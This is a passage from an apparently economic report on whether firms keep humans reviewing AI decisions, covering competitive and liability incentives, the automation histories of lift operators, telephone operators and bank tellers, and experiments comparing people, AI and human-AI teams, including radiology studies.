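Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They expect strict human oversight to put firms at a significant disadvantage, perhaps making them uncompetitive. Firms and workers would also stop investing in a skill once they expected AI to take it over. People would then be worse at the work by the time the AI was ready, which could make the expectation come true.

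The argument is strongest where speed is valuable and mistakes cost the firm little. Elsewhere, competition should hurt firms that review too much or too little. A company that spends $6 on a review worth $0.60 wastes $5.40 per invoice, and a cheaper rival can take its customers. A company that drops a $2 review worth $6 to it loses $4 per invoice, so rivals that keep their reviewers should gain.

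When human review prevents rare disasters, firms that wrongly drop it may take a long time to lose out to competitors. Suppose that dropping review saves a firm $1 million a year but adds a 2% yearly chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so dropping review is a bad decision. Yet about 82% of the firms that drop it will get through ten years without the disaster, and meanwhile they will look better run than rivals that kept it. And if a firm has only $20 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $400,000 a year, so dropping review is profitable for its owners.

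### Liability, customers and regulation

One reply is that the law can make firms bear the losses they cause. If the invoice company bears a fifth of the loss, it will pay up to $1.20 for review, and full liability would raise that to $6. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance for this reason, and expect AI firms to start competing over how much risk they can take on. Customers in that market would buy a guaranteed result rather than software.

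Liability gives firms a reason to prevent mistakes, but a better model or a second AI check may prevent them more cheaply than employing people. At an error rate of 0.2%, even full liability justifies only 72 seconds of the clerk's time. A bankrupt firm also can't pay more in damages than it has, which is why compulsory insurance matters for rare disasters.

Customers may also prefer to deal with people. Catalini and colleagues predict that goods and services labelled "human-made" or "human-approved" will sell for more as machine output becomes abundant. That premium could make up for a review's losses. If a review costs $2 and prevents only $0.60 of losses, the firm will keep it as long as customers pay at least $1.40 extra for it. But customers usually can't see whether the person who approved something actually read it, so they may pay extra for work that nobody checked. Kulveit and colleagues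 count boycotts and ethical buying among the ways people influence the economy, but they expect these to weaken if AI reduces what people earn.

Regulation can require every competitor to keep a human reviewer, so that no domestic firm gains by dropping one. Kulveit and colleagues think such rules will mostly be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster.

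In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence, and leave out the resistance and social conflict that the loss would provoke. This is somewhat unfair, since they do ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that they give no reason why this influence must always win. People have often invented a technology and then decided how far to use it. Jedlička predicts only that the trend could branch or reverse, not that resistance will succeed. Gwern similarly concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of autonomous AI, although the pressure to adopt it would remain.

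A rule that requires human approval can keep a person in the loop without making review worthwhile for the firm. If a clerk takes five minutes to review an invoice properly, the review costs the company $2.50. If it saves the company only $0.60, the company does better to have the clerk rubber-stamp each invoice in a few seconds, unless a regulator can detect this and will punish it.

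## What happened to occupations that were automated earlier

The cost models and the argument from competition both predict what happens in the long run. Lifts, telephone exchanges and cash machines have been around long enough to show how long people kept working alongside the machines and what eventually displaced those workers.

### One occupation in 270

In 1950 the US census sorted workers into about 270 detailed occupations. Bessen (2016), in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, reports that automation has since eliminated only one of them, the elevator operator.

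*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016), the longer paper behind that column, explains the method and gives the total as 271. The Census Bureau merges occupations that become too small, so a name can drop off the list while people still do the work. Bessen therefore started from a table that matches the 1950 occupations to the lists of 1990 and 2010. He looked at each occupation that the Bureau had renamed or merged and judged why it had left the list. Such matching is coarse. *Occupational Changes* (Wyatt and Hecker, 2006) notes that the research project behind the table cut the list to 230 occupations to make it consistent over time.

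Bessen attributes the loss of other occupations to causes other than automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 disappeared because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and five because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. A new product such as the telephone can therefore eliminate jobs without a machine taking over the workers' tasks.

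The count also misses a lot, because it treats an occupation as surviving if its name does, even if most of its tasks or workers have gone. Telephone operators count as a surviving occupation, although machines now connect nearly every call. Bessen acknowledges this, and argues that sixty years of extensive automation were almost entirely partial, and that partial automation can raise employment where full automation can't. The figure of one in 270 is good evidence that whole occupations seldom vanish, but weak evidence of how many people still work in them.

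Bessen doesn't count airline ticket kiosks as automation, because the traveller does work that an agent used to do. Even the lift is doubtful by that standard, since passengers now press the buttons themselves.

### Lift operators

Lift operators opened and closed the doors, drove the car with a lever and brought it level with the floor. Fox News, citing NPR, dates the automatic lift to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it.

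Technical limits probably contributed to the delay, along with discomfort. Early push-button lifts answered one call at a time, which was good enough for a small block of flats but useless in an office tower at nine in the morning. Manufacturers did not begin selling control systems that could run a group of lifts in a busy building without attendants until around 1950. They also fitted emergency stop buttons, telephones and doors that reopened when they touched a passenger, which partly replaced the reassurance an operator had provided.

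In September 1945, lift operators and other building staff in New York went on strike, and many office workers could not get to their desks. The strike showed owners how much their buildings depended on operators, which gave them a reason to replace operators apart from wages or accuracy. The effect of the strike is hard to separate from that of the new control systems, since they came within about five years of each other.

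An operator in a lift that could already run itself was close to what this report calls a human on the loop. The role mostly disappeared, though a few hotels and older buildings kept attendants, largely as a courtesy to guests. The job was narrow, so once the lift could drive, stop and handle the doors, the operator had no other work to move to. This fits the O-ring models' prediction that full automation should reach narrow jobs first.

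### Telephone operators

In the early telephone network, a caller told an operator whom they wanted to speak to, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 the American telephone industry employed about 140,000 operators, nearly two thirds of its workers.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the network, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used the company's archives to find out why replacing operators took nearly ninety years.

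AT&T didn't automate telephone switching sooner partly because the early machines weren't good enough. Its trials in the early 1900s showed no real saving over manual service, and mechanical switching took more than another decade to match operators on speed and errors. By then the company badly needed it. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion different pairs. The cost per call therefore rose as cities grew, and AT&T worried that it would run out of suitable young women to hire. In 1917 its engineers expected machines to cut the need for operators by 70–80%.

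But AT&T had built the rest of its business around the operator, who also timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who had the wrong number. To remove operators from local calls, the company had to find other ways to do this work, replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges and teach the public to dial. Telephone numbers in large cities consisted of an exchange name followed by four digits, so letters were printed beside the digits on the dial to let callers dial the start of the name.

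Even after AT&T had solved these problems, cost slowed the adoption of the machines in small places. The switch paid for itself by containing the complexity of big networks, and rural exchanges had little of it. The Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, was 32% dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940. At congressional hearings around 1940, people feared that machines would take over completely within a few years, but that took another 38 years. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that AT&T was a regulated monopoly but argue that regulation, if anything, encouraged it to invest in equipment.

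Dial spread slowly across cities, but when an exchange switched over, its local calls immediately stopped going through an operator. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a second study by Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), uses the different switching dates to compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. This comparison would be misleading if AT&T had picked cities where jobs for women were already growing or shrinking, but the archival study finds no link between the switch and local employment rates.

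After telephone exchanges were automated, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%, according to *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a Cato Institute summary of research by Feigenbaum and Gross. The women who were operators at the time did worst. A decade later, they were more likely than others to be in lower-paid work or to have no job. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through later censuses using family trees compiled by genealogists, because many of the women had married and changed their names.

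Young women who reached working age after the switch to dial telephones were no less likely to have a job than those before them. Growth in clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs, some of it in new kinds of work, made up for the lost switchboard jobs. A comparison between cities can't detect an effect that reached every city equally, so this result doesn't rule out a national effect on women's employment. But the gap between the two groups is plausible, and it is consistent with *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), which finds that new kinds of work go disproportionately to younger and more educated people.

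The operators who remained handled the exceptions, which were long-distance calls, enquiries and calls that had gone wrong. Nobody had to approve the machine's connections. For AT&T as a whole, the mixed arrangement lasted 59 years, mainly because some places switched long before others.

### Bank tellers

The first American cash machine appeared in 1969 (Brookings, *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, 2019). Customers were wary at first. When Citibank spent $50 million on the machines in 1977, most customers at one branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller (Oks, *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, 2026). But a transaction cost the bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller, and the machines were available all night.

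Bank tellers kept their jobs for decades despite the spread of cash machines. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to the economics blog econlife (2015). Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them other services.

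The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because cheaper branches offset most of the loss of teller jobs but not all of it. If each branch needs 35% fewer tellers, the number of branches has to grow by 54% to keep the total number of tellers the same. Growth of 43% would leave urban branches with about 7% fewer tellers than before. Oks also quotes a passage from Autor noting that deregulation, as well as the machines, encouraged banks to open new branches.

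The number of bank branches peaked around 2009, and teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and expects that number to fall another 13% by 2035. Oks reports a steeper fall, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, but counts only full-time tellers.

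Oks blames the smartphone because mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch, whereas the cash machine took over some of a teller's tasks inside it. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, also links branch closures to mobile and online banking.

Branch closures can't explain much of the early decline, although the timing fits. Reuters reported that by the end of 2015 banks had closed only 6% of the branches they had at the peak, yet the number of full-time tellers in Oks's series fell by 29% between 2010 and 2016. Most of the early loss must therefore have come from fewer full-time tellers in each branch, perhaps because banks moved some to part-time hours or because customers came less often. Most customers did still visit branches. The Federal Reserve (2018) reports that 84% of households with a bank account surveyed in 2016 had done so in the past year,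 although more than 70% of households already used online banking.

Banks have used both tellers and cash machines for 57 years. The machines have always completed withdrawals by themselves, so each machine withdrawal is fully automated, while the branch is partly automated. Tellers' work may have changed less than the story about their move into selling suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes their job mainly as cashing cheques, taking deposits and counting money, and says they may also recommend products.

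### Does automation rarely remove jobs?

| | Lift operators | Telephone operators | Bank tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first available | 1900 | 1889 (AT&T's first use 1919) | 1969 |
| Jobs while the machines spread | Operators stayed for about 50 years | About 140,000 in 1920, nearly 190,000 in 1930 | 500,000 in 1985, 527,000 in 2002 |
| Decline | Occupation gone from the census list by 2010 | 50–80% of young women's operator jobs, city by city | Nearly 30% since 2010 |
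| Mixed arrangement | About 50 years, then a gradual phase-out | 59 years at AT&T | 57 years so far |
| Work left to people | Courtesy | Long distance, enquiries, faults | Routine counter work, complex requests, sales |

Bank teller employment was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, but a long decline began around 2010. People often take the tellers' history as evidence that automation rarely removes jobs. A Fortune (2026) article applied it to AI and accurately described the stable period. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, said in an interview that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was created, but Oks points out that this hasn't been true for years.

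Employment in an occupation can hold up or grow for decades after a machine takes over its main task. There were about a third more telephone operators in 1930, eleven years after AT&T's first dial exchange, than in 1920. There were also more bank tellers in 2002, 33 years after the first American cash machine, than in 1985. The conclusion can therefore depend on the date at which someone stops counting, since an observer in 1930 or 2002 could have concluded that people would always work alongside these machines.

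Whether automation reduces employment in an occupation depends on demand. If a machine takes over a share f of the human work in each unit of output, sales have to grow to 1/(1 − f) times their old level to keep employment the same. That means twice the sales if the machine does half of the work, ten times if it does 90%, and fifty times if it does 98%. Few services could sell fifty times as much at any price. But according to Bessen, machines took over 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, and the number of weavers still rose because cheaper cloth sold in enormous quantities. Later, demand responded less to lower prices, and further automation reduced the number of weavers.

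Bessen also tested whether tellers were typical, using American data on computer use at work and employment since 1980. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers. Graphic designers with computers, for example, took over work from typesetters. Counting both effects, the gain was only 0.45% a year, and Bessen warns that computers may not have caused it. So automation in this period mostly moved jobs between occupations, and low-paid occupations tended to lose them.

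*False Alarmism* (2017), which generally argues against alarm about technology, finds that technology did not directly create more American jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. Growth in existing occupations made up the difference. That growth was good for the economy, but it did not help the former telephone operators who ended up in lower-paid work.

Forecasts of rapid full automation have a poor record too. In 2013, a study by Frey and Osborne classed 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers, as fully automatable with the technology available then. Three years later, Bessen found that none of them had been fully automated.

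The cases differ partly because one machine can do more of some jobs than of others. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which sharply reduced demand for operators, with a tool that does only academic economists' expense reports. The economists can spend the saved time on research, so demand for them may even rise. Operators whose main task was connecting local calls had much less other work to do.

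### Machines that keep improving

The older machines gained some new abilities over time. AT&T improved its switches for decades, and newer cash machines can issue debit cards and detect forged notes. But each improvement required new equipment in thousands of buildings, and none of the machines could learn a new kind of task by itself. A company that rents an AI model can get a better one without replacing anything on its premises.

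AI could spread much faster than dial telephones did, because some of AT&T's delay came from building and installing equipment, and software needs less of that. The time it takes to reorganise a business around the machine may not shrink as much. Suppose a firm's clerks approve refunds, notice fraud and explain the rules to customers, and AI takes over only the approvals. The firm has to find another way to do the other two tasks before it can remove the clerks, just as AT&T had to find another way to bill its callers.

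The histories are a worse guide to what happens to the work that people keep. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the effect on wages depends on which tasks a machine takes. If it takes the simple ones, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. If it takes the expert ones, more people can do what is left, and wages tend to fall. Both effects assume that some work is left for people. A bank that moved its tellers into selling in 1995 could be sure that cash machines would not take over that work too. AI might take over advising clients as well as writing reports, so staff who move from one to the other may have to move again before they have mastered the new work.

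In 2017 a group of leading researchers wrote that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* quotes the remark and reports that such scepticism has since weakened significantly, and that a growing body of economic theory considers machines that can do every task. Even in those models, machines don't necessarily do everything they could do better than people, because they may be more useful elsewhere.

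Customers could also spot the earlier machines' mistakes more easily. Callers knew at once when they had reached a wrong number, lift passengers could see which floor they were on, and bank customers could count their notes, so firms had little need to pay a person to approve each case. Mistakes in many of the tasks that firms now give to AI can take years to show, which is a reason to keep a person in the loop.

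## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Researchers can test whether a human check improves on an AI's decisions by giving the same cases to people alone, to an AI system and to people who can see the AI's answers, then comparing the scores.

If people with AI do better than people alone, the AI has augmented them. If they also do better than the AI alone, the result is called complementarity, or synergy. Evidence of augmentation is enough for a firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool for its staff, but a firm deciding whether it still needs the staff has to look for complementarity.

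### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments tested several set-ups.

The experiments measured different things, such as the percentage of correct answers or the size of a forecasting error. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

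People working with AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, giving people the AI would raise their score by about six points, while using whichever was better alone would add about two more.

Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI working alone is slightly unfair to the combination. Researchers identify the better one after seeing the scores, which sometimes means picking the one that was just lucky. A firm would also have to know in advance which one to use.

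Results varied widely by task. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which made up about 85% of the results. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples. On tasks where people created something, such as a summary or an image, combinations gained 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

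Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, but beat both by 0.46 when the people were better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. According to MIT Sloan, Thomas Malone's explanation is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

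That is a hypothesis, but simple arithmetic shows why the less accurate party would find it hard to judge when to overrule the other. If people's and the AI's mistakes on hotel reviews were independent, the AI would be right in about 69% of the cases where it disagreed with a person. The person would therefore need a good reason each time they overruled it, not just a general feeling of confidence.

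### Experiments since 2023

Most of the AI in those experiments was built to sort or predict, and all of it predates today's language models. The loss might already have been disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but again did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces that loss to 0.20.

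The estimated loss is less reliable than the number of papers suggests, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it were probably out of date by the time it was published.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found that people using generative AI produced more creative ideas than people working alone (g = 0.27). The gain was larger for laypeople (0.65) and close to zero for creative writing. These figures compare people with and without AI, so they don't show whether AI alone would have done as well.

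People and AI sometimes do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with the help of a language model and a conventional ordering algorithm. Averaged over three scenarios, they scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, and the language model with only the algorithm.

### 227 radiologists

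Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to find out why combinations of people and AI disappoint, which a pooled average can't show. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probability for each medical condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI never had the history. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays in all four setups, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

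Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored every reading against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When comparing a random patient who had the condition with a random patient who didn't, it ranked the first as more likely to have it 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ideal combination of the AI's estimate and the radiologist's would have done so 88% of the time, so the radiologists knew something the AI didn't.

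But showing them the AI's estimates did not make them more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. It also made them about 4% slower. Their readings improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray.

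Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20%, while the AI's estimate is 40%. If the AI's estimate rests on independent evidence, that evidence multiplies the odds by six, and the radiologist should move to 60%. If it rests only on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 20%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimate, the radiologist moves to about 32%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

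Given these mistakes, they calculate that a hospital would do best to send most cases either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if radiologists correctly combined its predictions with their own judgment, so training might change the answer. The AI was also an image classifier from 2019. The MASAI trial of breast screening, discussed in the next section, tested a different division of work with real patients.

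### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, but people can also accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

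How much a fall that large counts against the arrangement depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, a fall from 80% to 30% on those cases lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A gain of three points on the other 95% would more than make up for it.

The same paper reports a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Athey and colleagues' model predicts this loss of attention.

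People may also become worse at catching mistakes even while their overall accuracy improves. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, groups of three gave the right answer on 36.7% of the items that the AI got wrong. When they could see the AI's top three candidate answers, this fell to 20.6%. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences may explain part of the fall. If the clerk who checks invoices also caught 44% fewer mistakes, each review would be worth 44% less.

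Doctors in a 2023 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) seem not to have used good advice available from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. According to eWeek, the trial split 50 doctors into two groups of 25. Both groups diagnosed patients from written case descriptions using the usual reference sources, and one group also had GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), the published report, concludes that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, and that GPT-4 alone did better than both groups. It scored roughly 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it. Either the doctors got worse answers out of GPT-4 than the researchers did, or they rejected good ones. Written case descriptions also suit a language model, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant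 facts.

### Why honest confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that asking a person and an AI how sure they are, and then following whichever is surer, can backfire. This holds even if both are calibrated, meaning that when either gives a claim a 75% probability, the claim is true 75% of the time.

Suppose a clerk and an AI each review the same 18 refund claims, four of which are false. Each estimates the probability that a claim is genuine and approves it if that estimate is above 50%.

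| Claims | Truth | Clerk's estimate | AI's estimate | Clerk's mistakes | AI's mistakes | Mistakes if the surer one decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Genuine | 75% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Genuine | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Genuine | 100% | 33% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Genuine | 33% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | False | 75% | 33% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | False | 33% | 75% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | | | | 3 | 3 | 4 |

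Both are calibrated. For example, the clerk gives eight claims a 75% chance of being genuine, and six of them are. Each makes three mistakes alone, but following whichever is more confident produces four. Averaging their estimates also produces four, because the average of 75% and 33% is 54%.

The theorem covers every fixed rule for turning such estimates into a yes or a no. To avoid ever doing worse than both parties, a rule must always follow the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain or an estimate is exactly 50%.

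The exception for certainty is useful in practice. If the AI decides the claims it is 100% sure about and the clerk decides the rest, the mistakes fall from three to two. Peng and colleagues compare this arrangement to tennis and football, where officials leave some line and offside calls to a machine.

A firm can do better still if it has records of how past cases turned out. At this desk, whenever the clerk or the AI gave an estimate of 75% and the other gave 33%, the claim was false. A manager who noticed this could refuse all such claims and make no mistakes. Neither the clerk nor the AI could find the pattern from their own estimates alone.

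The theorem is about the worst case, and it treats every mistake as equally bad. It doesn't show how often real tasks look like the table. But it does mean that a firm has to measure how a careful person and a well-tested AI perform together, rather than assume that pairing them will help.

### Dividing the cases, and what happens as AI improves

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work to some extent, although those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

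Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested one way to divide cases between people and AI. Members of the public judged whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. If a calibrated AI is 95% sure, accepting its answer gives 95% accuracy. People who saw such confident estimates were less accurate, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When the AI was unsure, people knew enough to improve on its answers.

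The best policy was exception handling, in which people decided only the cases where the AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's estimate for those cases made almost no difference. The researchers used the first stage of the experiment to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested them all. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best policy would still send some cases to people, though far fewer, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This estimate is based on the earlier human results, with no new participants. If it is right, a firm doing this kind of fact-checking would have little reason to keep paying people.

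Chess went through a similar change over a longer period. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match for the first time. The following year Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a program. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. They used ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had programs. They contributed mostly by knowing which positions the programs should examine more deeply.

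It is harder to say when people stopped adding anything. Gwern says human mistakes began to matter more around 2007. But the writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42. That count is weak evidence, because it depends on how many of each entered and whom they played. In top-level correspondence chess today, players may use programs and have days to think about each move. Nearly all games end in draws, so whatever people still contribute there seldom changes the result.

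In chess, people kept improving the machines' play for at least eight years, and perhaps 17, after a machine could beat the best human players. An AI that is better than people on average does not immediately make them useless. But chess players had a strong incentive to learn exactly where their programs were weak, and few office workers who approve an AI's output study it that closely.

### Why a firm might keep a person who makes results worse

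A firm can have a good reason to let people change an AI's output even if their changes make it worse on average. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment on this in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. They asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland, to predict other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and knew that the two were equally accurate.

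When students had to accept the model's advice without changing it, they chose to use the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust the advice, that figure rose by seven percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, even though a human check matters most when the error is large.

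In a firm, the extra uptake could be worth the lost accuracy. Suppose an AI forecast saves £10 whenever an employee uses it instead of guessing. If employees can't adjust the forecasts and uptake is 66%, the average saving is £6.60 per forecast. If they can adjust them and uptake is 73%, the firm saves more as long as the adjustments reduce each £10 saving by less than about 96p. If they reduce it by £2, the firm would do better to forbid adjustments, even though some staff will ignore the AI.

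This reason applies only where staff are free to ignore the AI. A firm that can connect the AI to its payment system doesn't need to persuade staff to use it. The right to adjust may therefore matter most while an AI is new, or in professions such as medicine where people have a lot of control over how they work.

### What short experiments miss

Most experiments count mistakes without weighing how serious they are. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth including people who lower average accuracy if they prevent a few very serious errors. An ordinary experiment is too small to show whether they do. If 100 participants judge 30 cases each, and the AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, there is only a 26% chance that the experiment will include even one such mistake.

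Participants also get little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any set-up with such feedback.

People and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when people had feedback (0.12), and worse when they didn't (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This suggests that explanations may mislead people who can't find out whether they were good. The evidence is tentative, because no study directly compared feedback with no feedback, and few of the results involved both feedback and explanations.

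If feedback explains the difference, a reviewer in a real job could do much better or much worse than the participants. A warehouse manager soon finds out whether an order was too large, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults and never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Reviewers may also get worse over time, but a single session is too short to show whether doctors lose skills they stop using, or whether attention drifts as it does among pilots who watch an autopilot for hours.

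Finally, nobody in these experiments is held responsible for mistakes. Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not significantly change how the AI's advice affected them. Their readings were about as accurate as the original hospital diagnoses of the same patients, which suggests that they took the work seriously. But a radiologist who misses a tumour at work can be sued. That threat might make people check the AI more carefully, or it might make them afraid to overrule it. It could also lead them to approve the AI's conclusions without checking them, if the signature is all that anyone inspects.

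## Medical imaging: randomised trials and deployment

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better than people within five years, or ten at most. The job looked easy to automate because scans are already digital and much of the work is recognising patterns in them.

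The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that training places reached a record 1,208 in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Mousa's lower pay figure of $520,000 is 48% above the 2015 average, but consumer prices rose by about a third over the same decade, so most of that increase is inflation.

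Hinton has since said that his prediction was only about analysing images. In that narrower form, it has held up better than his advice to stop training radiologists. As early as 2017, a model called CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays. But specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years, so hospitals that stopped training people in 2016 would have had too few new radiologists from about 2022, when there was already a shortage.

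### Why radiologists kept their jobs

AI has so far done little of the reading of scans. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had started to pilot or deploy it reported a high degree of success. The employment figures therefore come from a period when hospitals were adopting AI slowly, and we can't tell from them what would happen to radiologists if AI read most of the scans.

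Most radiology models look for only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these conditions account for only a minority of American scans. A model's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply its training data.

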